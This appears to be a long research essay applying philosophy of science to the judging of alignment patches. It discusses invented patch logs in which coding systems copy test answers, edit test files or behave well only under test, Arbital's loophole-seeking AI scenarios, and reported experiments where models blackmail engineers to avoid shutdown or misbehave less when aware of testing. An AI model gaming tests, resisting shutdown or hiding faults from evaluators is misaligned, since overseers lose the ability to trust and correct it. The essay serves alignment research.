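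A rival, wave mechanics, began with a paper by Louis de Broglie in 1924. Wave mechanics explained Bohr's basic rules and led to the discovery that beams of electrons behave like waves. It also gave good reasons for several of the late patches, including $m(m+1)$, so those patches had been correct. They were ad hoc because Bohr's programme couldn't explain why they worked. Someone about to abandon an approach should keep a list of the patches that worked for no known reason, because whatever replaces the approach will have to explain them.

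### From theories to designs

Few people have applied this kind of philosophy to alignment in any detail, so the translation has to be done mostly from scratch. Many researchers call the field "pre-paradigmatic", after the historian Thomas Kuhn, who used *paradigm* for the shared assumptions and standards scientists use to choose problems. The essay *What just happened?* uses the word more loosely. It describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm that helped three leading AI companies advance toward more powerful systems in the name of safety. This is a complaint about the research's effects, and one could accept it without knowing whether the research was progressive in Lakatos's sense.

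Some of Lakatos's terms for research programmes apply easily to alignment. The hard core of an approach is its central idea, for example that people can judge what an AI does if they have enough help. The protective belt is everything specific to a scheme, such as how the raters work and what help they get. The positive heuristic might be to find out what the raters don't know and give them a way to learn it. When the scheme fails, either the central idea or one of the details is wrong, and researchers normally start with the details.

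Prediction is harder to translate, because a scheme is a design rather than a claim that could be true or false. It does come with the claim that a system built this way will do what its developers intend, but that claim already covers every situation, so a patch can't broaden it. A patch can still commit its author to specific results that the old version would not have produced. There seem to be two good substitutes for a novel prediction.

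One sign that a series of patches is not degenerating is that a patch prevents a failure nobody had listed when its author wrote it. To test for this, other people invent new ways for the system to fail after the author finishes the patch, and the team runs the old and new versions on all of them. Without the old version's results, the team can't tell whether the patch prevented a failure or the failure would never have happened.

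A known failure can also count in a patch's favor if the patch's author didn't use that failure in designing it. The philosopher Elie Zahar noticed that Lakatos's original rule gave Einstein no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, since astronomers had known about the problem for most of a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zahar proposed that an old fact is novel for a programme if researchers didn't design its hard core to explain that fact, and Lakatos accepted the change. Applying the same test to patches requires an honest record of what each author used.

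The other substitute is a numerical forecast of a measurable quantity, which the author makes before the test. Lakatos cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who observed that better measurements make tests harder for theories in physics but easier for many theories in psychology. A physical theory predicts an exact value, so precise instruments are more likely to expose an error. Many psychological theories predict only that two groups will differ, and with enough data almost any two groups do. Forecasting that a patch will reduce the share of deceptive answers from 12% to below 4% is therefore a harder test than forecasting only that it will reduce deception. Newer models may also improve without the patch, so the right comparison is again with the unpatched scheme on the same model.

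The patched system must also keep doing what the old one did well. Refusing every request would prevent any failure someone could think of, but it would make the system useless.

If a scheme exists only on paper, it has to be tested with hypothetical cases instead of experiments. These can show theoretical progress, and the ELK prizes had a similar rule that a proposal had to force the judges to find a new counterexample. Empirical progress can only be shown once somebody builds the system.

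Debate has a mixed record by these standards. Cross-examination was theoretically progressive because it did more than fix the problem that prompted it, but the theory did not predict obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate predicts the honest prover's payoff, which developers can check. But it gives up on unstable honest arguments, so it fails the condition that a new version must keep the old one's successes, unless those successes were never real. Arguably, they weren't, since a judge who accepted such an argument had no way of knowing that it was honest.

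### Two patch logs

In this invented example, two teams train AI systems to write software and reward every program that passes a set of tests. Each team finds that its system has copied the expected answers from the test file into the program it wrote.

Team A's guiding idea is that tests can judge a program as long as the team bans the tricks that fool them.

| Failure | Patch | New claim | Result | Score |
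|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program contains the expected answers | Penalize programs that contain them | None | None | Empty |
| 2. The program contains the answers in scrambled form | Penalize long lists of constants | Under 2% of programs will cheat on ten new projects | 15% cheated | Unconfirmed |
| 3. The program edits the test file | Make the file read-only | None | None | Empty |
| 4. The program detects tests and behaves well only then | Stop training after 10,000 steps, because cheating rose later | Cheating will also fall by half in another programming language | It fell by 60% | Foreign |
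| 5. The program hides its error messages, so crashes look like passes | Stop counting this as cheating | None | None | Empty |

Team B's guiding idea is that a system can't tailor its program to a test it knows nothing about. The team's heuristic is to find each way information about the tests reaches the system and block it.

| Failure | Patch | New claim | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
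| 1. The program contains the expected answers | Write the tests after the system submits its program | This will also stop unlisted tricks that rely on knowing the answers | Outsiders invented 20 such tricks. 14 fooled the old scheme and 3 fooled the new one | Progressive |
| 2. The program detects tests and behaves well only then | Run the tests on copies of users' machines | The gap between error rates in testing and in use will shrink from 12 percentage points to under 3 | It shrank to 2 | Progressive |
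| 3. The system guesses the test inputs, which follow a pattern | Take the inputs from records of real use | Users will report half as many bugs | They reported 10% fewer | Unconfirmed |
| 4. Programs fail on rare inputs that the records don't include | Have the system write a second program for the same task, and test both wherever they disagree | This will expose errors in old programs that passed every earlier test | It exposed errors in 31 of 200 | Progressive |
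| 5. Both programs make the same mistake, because one system wrote both | Have a separately trained system write the second program | Shared mistakes will fall from 8% of tasks to under 4% | They fell to 3% | Progressive |

Teams A and B each logged five failures and five patches, so those counts alone don't distinguish them. Four of Team B's five new claims came true, compared with one of Team A's two.

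Team A's one success is ending training early, which also worked in a second programming language. But banning tricks doesn't explain why 10,000 steps is the right number, so when the team trains a larger model, it won't know whether to raise the number, lower it or leave it alone. The team's last patch is monster-barring, and it is the worst of the five because the users' programs still crash.

Team B's third patch missed its forecast badly. Lakatos's standard allows for such a miss, and this one was useful because the remaining bugs led the team to the rare inputs. If the fourth and fifth patches had also missed, the series would look much more like a degenerating one, even though every patch would still have come from the same idea.

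Team B's good record doesn't make its system safe. A program could pass every test and still send users' data to a stranger, and none of the five patches addresses that. A patch with a poor score can still be useful. Team A was obviously right to make the test file read-only, and Team B should probably do it too, but the patch isn't a reason to believe that banning tricks will eventually work.

### Feyerabend's objection

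The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's method has no rule for when to abandon a research programme. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. He concluded that the standards are only "verbal ornaments" without a time limit.

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. A researcher may stick with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but must not deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, as long as one isn't deceiving oneself about the risk. The programmes' records have to be public at all times. But he also said that journals should refuse the researcher's papers and foundations should refuse funding.

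That last remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was not giving advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as a dilemma. If funders act on the scores, they will end some programmes that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on them, the standard is barely different from having none. Lakatos had years to answer this before he died in 1974, but in his letters to Feyerabend he threatened to demolish him without developing a reply. The encyclopedia still treats the problem as open.

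The dilemma is less severe in alignment, because the decision whether to release a system sets a time limit. A scheme's record up to that point is relevant to the decision, whatever might happen later. A researcher can reasonably keep working on a scheme that has just failed three forecasts, while developers reasonably refuse to rely on it. But a funder who can support only one of two applicants still has to guess which programme will recover, and their records are only part of the evidence.

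Another of Lakatos's rules should not carry over to alignment. He held that nobody should count a theory as falsified until a better one exists. This rule is plausible in physics, where giving up Newton's theory in 1860 would have left astronomers without a theory to calculate with. But developers who have no adequate alignment scheme can decline to build the system and keep doing research, so the lack of a better scheme isn't a reason to trust the one they have.

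### Counting solved problems

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, thought that Lakatos put too much weight on prediction. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he argued that science aims to solve problems. We should therefore judge a line of research by weighing the number and importance of the problems it has solved against those of the difficulties it leaves or creates, including conceptual ones such as internal contradictions. Explaining an old fact counts as solving a problem, even if the explanation leads to no new predictions.

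Laudan's method of counting solved problems seems to suit designs better than Lakatos's, since developers care more about solving problems than about making surprising forecasts. But the count depends on how problems are divided. If copying answers in plain text and copying them in scrambled form are different problems, Team A solved two with its first two patches (assuming the second worked at all), while Team B solved only one by writing its tests late. A team could improve its score by dividing its failures more finely. Laudan weights problems by importance, but that leaves a lot to judgment. Counting causes would be better, because both kinds of copying would then count as one problem. But testing whether two failures have the same cause means removing the supposed cause and seeing whether both disappear. That involves a prediction about a failure the patch's author wasn't working on,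 so Laudan's method, applied carefully, needs something like Lakatos's.

Laudan is more helpful on the problems that patches create. Lakatos had made a related point in an earlier paper about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to work out how strongly evidence supports a theory. Carnap's work was closer to mathematics than to science, so nobody could fault it for failing to predict new facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos complained that Carnap had started by asking how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Each paper solved a problem, but more and more of the problems came from earlier papers. Lakatos didn't object to changing the question if the new one was at least as interesting.

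A patch log could have another column recording whether each failure was there at the start or came from an earlier patch. Team B's fifth failure came from its fourth patch, which introduced the second program. One such entry is nothing to worry about. If most recent entries were like this, the team would mainly be fixing problems its own patches had caused, and it should ask whether users' programs had become any more reliable.

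Laudan also distinguished between accepting a line of research and pursuing it. It can make sense to pursue a new idea because it is solving problems quickly, while still relying on an older one that has solved more of them. This distinction answers Feyerabend better than Lakatos did, because it gives researchers and developers separate criteria. Researchers should look at how fast a scheme is improving, and developers at how well it works now.

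### Young programmes

A new research programme nearly always has more failures than successes. Copernicus claimed in 1543 that the Earth circles the sun, which implies that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody detected this shift until 1838. If people had judged ideas by simply counting failures, they would have abandoned most good ones early, and the same would presumably be true of good alignment schemes.

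Lakatos wanted people to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades before their predictions start to succeed. He suggested asking whether the programme would count as progressive if its established rival didn't exist, so that a new idea doesn't lose simply because an old one explained the facts first. But a young programme's patches still have to claim something new, which anyone can check on the day a patch appears, even though confirming the claim takes time. A young scheme with ten open failures and a bold forecast attached to every patch is in better shape than one with three open failures and no forecasts.

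Some schemes have no recent patches or tests to score. Lakatos used "stagnating" and "degenerating" interchangeably, but Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues for a neutral category between progress and degeneration. The distinction is useful in alignment because it separates a scheme left untouched for two years because its author changed jobs from one that five people spent two years patching without producing any predictions.

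A theory can be vindicated long after it seems to have failed. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit. His followers blamed impure samples and kept improving the methods of purification. Their partial success encouraged some chemists but didn't satisfy others. The chemist Jean Stas gave up in 1860 and declared that the theory had no foundation. The solution came about a century after Prout's paper. Chemists had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure substances, but chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave identically in chemical reactions and have weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos admits that he has tidied up this history, since Prout insisted that chlorine weighed exactly 36. He also notes that the solution came from a distant line of research on the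 structure of the atom. Better purification, the only kind of patch that Prout's followers were making, would never have produced it.

Lakatos himself could judge too quickly. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, and compared it unfavorably with a rival that explained them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain the rise, because the later groups were the children and grandchildren of the earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this put the environmental programme in the lead, and calls the episode "at least a bit embarrassing". The method allows for such reversals, but only if people treat a verdict as an assessment of the record so far. Anyone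 who declares an alignment scheme degenerating should give the date and the log, so that others can see which new results would change the verdict.

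## Why a blocked failure returns in a nearby form

In the invented patch logs, Team A penalized its system for copying test answers into a program, and the system began copying them in scrambled form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first alignment researchers, thinks developers should expect this. He explained many of his ideas on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. According to its article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if developers ban the option a system finds when it searches for the highest score, the system moves to the best option the ban doesn't cover, which is often almost the same as the banned one.

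### How a penalty moves the problem

Suppose a system gives every option $a$ a score $U(a)$ and picks the best one, $X$. The developers object to $X$, so they write a penalty $P$ that is large for anything matching their description of $X$ and zero for everything else. The system now picks

$$X' = \arg\max_a \,[\,U(a) - P(a)\,]$$

The penalty doesn't change $U$, so other options that share the features that gave $X$ a high score still score highly. Say the system is supposed to make people happy, and it scores giving them heroin at 100, giving them cocaine at 97 and telling them jokes at 5. A penalty of 100 on heroin puts cocaine in first place, with jokes still 92 points behind.

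Arbital has a longer version of this story. An AI has the goal of human happiness, which it measures by the state of people's brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers, who give it more computing power. Each time it gets a little smarter, it thinks of a plan that the earlier patches don't cover.

| The AI's new plan | What the programmers then penalize |
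|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with an exception for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
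| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of natural opiates, then look after their twitching bodies | Nothing, because the AI can now prevent the programmers from editing it |

The story gives the programmers favorable conditions, since they notice every plan before the AI carries it out and can edit the AI's goal six times. Arbital says even the last plan might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new ideas with its users and kept letting them correct it, but advises against relying on this.

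After the sixth patch, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. It would do this whether the patch had solved the problem or the AI just hadn't thought of the next bad option yet, so good behavior after a patch is weak evidence that the patch worked.

All six patches are about drugs, though they do get broader. The first covers one drug, and the third covers every psychoactive drug that the AI might force on someone. But the fault lies in the goal, which counts a drugged brain as a happy one.

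### When the argument applies

Arbital lists three preconditions for a blocked failure to return in a nearby form. One is that the system is searching for something, so a substitute can meet the same criterion as the blocked option. A program that takes its replies from a fixed list won't find a substitute if someone deletes an entry.

Another condition is that the options are too varied for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant ones. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition. If a programmer forbids a player from using the center square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none is strategically almost the same.

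The remaining precondition is that nobody has been able to specify exactly what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for people to specify which moves are good, but they can specify exactly which final positions are wins. A program that searches well for wins therefore doesn't need a patch for every bad move, though one that searches badly might. If an early chess program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some reason, a rule against this might lead it to move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

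People looking for ways around a law often meet all three conditions. American drug makers used to delay generic competitors by obtaining one 30-month stay after another, until Congress limited them to a single stay per generic application in 2003. Some paid the generic company to wait, and the Supreme Court opened such deals to antitrust challenges in 2013. Some switched patients to a slightly different version of the drug, and bills to stop this had still not passed in 2026. Every fix left the profit from delay in place, though companies didn't necessarily take up each tactic because they had lost the previous one. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in a simulation of these rules and patched each loophole it exploited. The model kept the same basic exploit and adapted its wording to the patches.

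### Eurisko

The program Eurisko is a popular real-life example. Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat used it to design a fleet for the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a science-fiction war game with hundreds of pages of rules. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that most entrants brought about 20 lightly armored ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons, and it won easily.

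Much of Eurisko's success came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough people to run the ship. Its fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would effectively start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

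The organizers then prohibited repairs and made other changes, but the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole made it worthwhile for players to sink their own damaged ships, which would otherwise reduce the fleet's agility. Lenat won again in 1982. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the organizers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

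This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results every morning, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests the game may also have been easy to beat for anyone willing to simulate thousands of battles. It should now be possible to check some of this. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the lost code in a public archive in 2023, and other enthusiasts have got it running.

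Most ships in the 1981 fleet were slow and armored, while most in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armor. Both fleets scored highly because the rulebook modeled combat unrealistically in many places, and it still did after the rule change. So a failure that returns may look quite different from the original, and developers who watch only for close copies could miss it.

Another episode involved a better patch. Eurisko could write new rules for its own reasoning, and it rated each rule by its contribution. One new rule quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He could have banned that trick, but Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he might add. Instead, he moved a small part of the code to where the rest of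 the program couldn't modify it, which also protected that code from tricks that hadn't appeared yet.

### How many patches it takes

Suppose 1,000 bad options score higher than the one the developers intended. If each patch removes a single option, they need 1,000 rounds. If each patch removes half of the options that are left, they need only about 10, because $1{,}000/2^{10}$ is just under 1. More generally, if there are $N$ bad options and each patch removes a share $g$ of those remaining, the number of rounds is about

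$$n \approx \frac{\ln N}{-\ln(1-g)}$$

| What each patch removes | Rounds for 1,000 bad options | Rounds for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One option | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% of those left | 687 | 916 |
| 10% of those left | 66 | 87 |
| 50% of those left | 10 | 13 |

A patch has to remove every bad option that scores higher than the acceptable ones. Suppose there are 1,000 of these and the patch removes 999. A system that picked options at random would make a bad choice about a thousand times less often, but a system that always picks the highest score would still choose the bad option that is left.

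The second column of results represents a smarter system that can think of ten times as many options. Developers who remove one option at a time now need 9,000 more patches, while those who remove half at a time need only about three more, provided the old patches work equally well on new options. In that case, the ten old patches would already exclude all but about 9 of the 9,000 new options, and three more would deal with those. If the old patches cover none of the new options, the developers need about 13 more.

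Whether patching can succeed therefore depends mostly on how well each patch generalizes, which developers can try to measure. When outsiders tested Team B's first patch, the number of tricks that worked fell from 14 to 3, a drop of 79%. At that rate, five rounds of patching would be enough for 1,000 bad options. Team A did not test its first patch this way, so it could not tell whether it needed four more rounds or 999.

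The formula is optimistic in at least two ways. Early patches tend to remove the options that are easiest to describe, so later patches will probably remove a smaller share. Each round also begins with a failure that the developers have to notice and survive, and in the happiness story they run out of rounds while the AI still has options left.

### Two sources of patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if simple solutions can be expected to move it somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable, but the obvious patches are expected to remove only a small share of the bad options. Arbital gives two reasons why this might be so.

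One reason is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. An AI can't achieve much after someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on, and banning one way of resisting shutdown leaves that reason intact. Specifying the goal exactly doesn't remove it either. Chess programs avoid the problem only because they can only make legal moves. An AI that cared only about winning at chess, but could also send emails and copy files, would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

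The other is *complexity of value*, the claim that no short description captures what people want. Arbital illustrates it with an AI that tries to do good by making people smile:

1. The AI proposes to attach metal pins to people's lips. The programmers change its goal to the brain states that usually cause smiles.
2. It proposes heroin. The programmers exclude artificial drugs.
3. It proposes to alter people's genes so that their brains produce opiates naturally. The programmers explain that happiness should come from events in people's lives.
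4. It proposes to put everyone in a simulation where those events seem to happen.

Each new goal is still much simpler than what the programmers meant, so the outcome that scores highest on it is one they didn't intend. They may not notice how much they have left out, because a single ordinary word can stand for a lot of detail. A chemist who tried to define "poisonous" by molecular structure, for example, would need an extremely long and irregular list.

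These two causes require different repairs. If an AI resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal, developers need to change that incentive, and teaching it more about human values may not help. If it proposes metal pins because its goal is too simple, developers need to supply the missing information.

### Burglars and earthquakes

AI researchers have faced a similar problem before. Suppose a burglar alarm usually means a burglar, but earthquakes also set it off. Someone who hears the alarm should suspect a burglar, but should mostly drop that suspicion if they learn there has just been an earthquake.

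Ordinary logic can't represent this change of mind, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore invented *nonmonotonic logics*, in which a new fact can remove a conclusion. But they still had to write rules such as "alarm implies burglar", "earthquake implies alarm" and "alarm and earthquake together imply no burglar", and according to Arbital, the list of special cases never ended.

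A *Bayesian network*, which records what causes what and how likely each cause is, doesn't need a rule for the exception. Say there is a burglary on 1 night in 100 and, independently, an earthquake on 1 night in 1,000, and either one always sets off the alarm. The alarm then rings with probability $1 - 0.99 \times 0.999 \approx 0.011$, so

$$P(\text{burglar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.01}{0.011} \approx 91\%, \qquad P(\text{burglar} \mid \text{alarm, earthquake}) = 1\%$$

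News of the earthquake fully explains the alarm and returns the chance of a burglary to its usual 1%. Someone who learns that thunderstorms also set off the alarm can add storms as a third cause, and the network works out every combination of the three.

The special cases kept coming because the rules left out the causes. Once researchers could represent the causes, they no longer had to write the exceptions by hand. Similarly, an alignment approach that keeps needing patches may be missing a concept that would make most of them unnecessary.

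According to Arbital, we are unlikely to find such a concept for human values. Mathematical ability seems to have a common core. A system that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture without help could probably work out Gödel's theorem without anyone programming it in separately. But values, in this view, consist of many independent parts. An AI that has learned not to harm people's bodies may have learned nothing about whether they mind living in a simulation.

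### What happens when the system gets smarter

Arbital concludes that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break badly at a much higher level. The developers will have tested their patches only against the options the weaker system could find. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because a patch that stops the visible failure lets the company release its product.

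The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagrees in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He expects future advances to resemble past ones, which caused ordinary engineering problems but didn't make existing alignment techniques useless.

In terms of the calculation, Pope expects old patches to cover a good share of the new options, and Yudkowsky expects them to cover very few. The past record supports Pope as long as systems improve gradually. It is less reassuring about the first system that can hide its plans or stop people from editing it, because developers will not have patched a system like that before.

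Arbital's preferred remedy avoids this dispute. Developers would allow only actions in categories they had already approved, instead of allowing everything except a list of banned actions. New options would start out forbidden, so a smarter system wouldn't need more patches. However, it also couldn't use a harmless new idea until someone approved it, which would be a serious drawback in a system built to have new ideas.

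### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asked whether a system could learn what its patches have in common. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and so on through red, black and mauve-turquoise. Armstrong suggests giving the robot all these patches as examples so that it can infer that it shouldn't break vases. He then asks whether an AI could generalize much further, from rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people to a rule against imprisoning small children. He also asks whether it could do this without simply learning to manipulate whoever writes the patches.

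A commenter on the post was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a network should learn it. Another commenter replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "do whatever gets the button pressed" may be simpler than any description of what they want, and it fits the data just as well. Armstrong later said that he no longer really agreed with his post.

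More recent work suggests that examples alone don't determine what a system learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about a set of intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of good behavior. Models fine-tuned on identical examples could still learn different values, depending on the documents used earlier. This is encouraging for Armstrong's proposal because it gives developers a way to influence which pattern a system learns. But it also means that a long list of patches won't necessarily teach the system the pattern developers intended.

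### Do language models already know the pattern?

Current language models can recognize all seven plans in the happiness story as terrible, although nobody wrote a rule against each one. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should change people's minds about complexity of value. He writes that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and could state its judgments when asked. Developers could therefore use a later model as a "human value function" instead of writing one by hand.

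Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they always expected advanced AI to understand human values and that the hard part is getting it to care about them. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 doesn't solve this part. But he cites talks and papers in which MIRI researchers also described writing down the right goal as a serious difficulty, and he thinks this difficulty now looks smaller. *Alignment is proven tractable* makes a similar case, but warns that a problem can be tractable and still unsolved.

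Barnett seems right that language models have weakened the argument from complexity of value. A patch such as "don't do anything people would find horrifying" was useless when no machine could interpret it, but now it covers a huge number of cases. Language models help much less with instrumental convergence, because an AI that resists shutdown to finish its task may already know that people would object.

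Using a model's judgment as the penalty is also risky because a second system that searches for plans the model approves of will tend to find the ones it misjudges. A model that catches 99.9% of bad plans may be excellent protection against a system that mostly proposes ordinary plans, but a system that searches millions of plans for the highest score could still find a bad one that the model misses. So how hard the system searches matters at least as much as how well the model understands people.

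### Whether to expect a search at all

Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, agreed with nearly everything Yudkowsky had written about nearest unblocked strategies, but saw it as a reason to abandon the whole class of designs that pursue an explicitly defined goal. He thought such designs would probably fail for many other reasons too, and that reasonable researchers wouldn't spend their time patching them. He therefore didn't expect nearest unblocked strategies to be a problem.

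Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximize something over a rich set of options. Christiano had proposed *approval-directed* agents, which choose actions that a person would approve of and don't pursue a goal of their own. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that these would also turn out to be maximizers once someone worked out the design in more detail.

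Giving an AI scruples doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* defends relying on an AI's refusal to do certain things whatever the consequences. But it acknowledges the concern that an AI that also has long-term goals could look for the nearest harmful strategy its scruples don't forbid.

Language models give some support to both sides of the argument. They first learn to imitate text, which doesn't reward them for finding loopholes. Developers then train many of them by reinforcement learning, which is itself a search for whatever earns a high score, even if the model never consciously looks for anything. Liu and colleagues compared the two situations on 32 sets of rules based on real regulations. A model that only saw the growing list of patches found 43% of the loopholes that regulators had historically closed, while one that also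 went through reinforcement learning found 61%. These were simulations with another language model as the judge, so the exact figures may not mean much outside them. But the results suggest that a list of prohibitions adequate before reinforcement learning may not be adequate afterwards.

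## What patches have done in trained models

The number of patches a scheme needs depends on how well each one generalizes, and researchers have started to measure this in trained language models. They patch a model with a known failure, then look for the failure in situations the patch doesn't directly address. Patches that looked equally good on the original test have performed very differently in these other situations.

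### Training on the test

In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* experiments, language models from several developers worked as autonomous agents in fictional companies. Some did harmful things when it served their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This happened only in simulations. Claude, Anthropic's model, misbehaved less when it said it was in a test.

The obvious patch was to train Claude on situations similar to those in which it had misbehaved. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for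 a crime.

The patch worked better when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, reducing misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations.

The researchers got better results from a less obvious patch, training Claude on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude takes no action in these conversations, so they look very different from the tests. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.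 When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the blackmail. They concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap, rather than that some part of its training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, so when Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Two results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. And training on documents about the constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories didn't focus on blackmail. In Lakatos's terms, the faulty lemma was the assumption that good behavior in chat would carry over to work as an agent.

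Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Penalizing visible misbehavior can hide a fault without removing it. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky for this reason, since developers lose a way to detect misalignment and may get little real improvement.

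### Reading about well-behaved AIs

Training on documents doesn't always work as well as it did for Anthropic. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an attempt at *midtraining*, an extra stage between a model's initial training on internet text and its later training. OpenAI made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs choose to behave well, and another on the same number in which AIs choose to behave badly. The third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

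On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In most chat tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did about as well as the one trained on documents about good AIs, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. The patch therefore worked only on questions close to the documents OpenAI had used in training.

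The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may simply have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. Without the copy trained on documents about bad AIs, they might have credited the good examples with the improvement in chat. Few tests of patches include a control like this, and more should.

It isn't clear why Anthropic's documents worked better. Anthropic emphasizes teaching reasons, but OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues found that documents about a set of values had more effect when followed by examples of matching behavior, so documents may mainly change what a model learns from later training. The results also overlap a little, since blackmail was the only chat test in which reading about good AIs worked clearly better than reading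 about bad ones.

OpenAI has had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted when others tried to provoke bad behavior. So patches can generalize well, and have done so at more than one company.

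### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

Models that learn to cheat on coding exercises sometimes start behaving badly in other ways. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many others. A model that learns to write insecure code, for instance, may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

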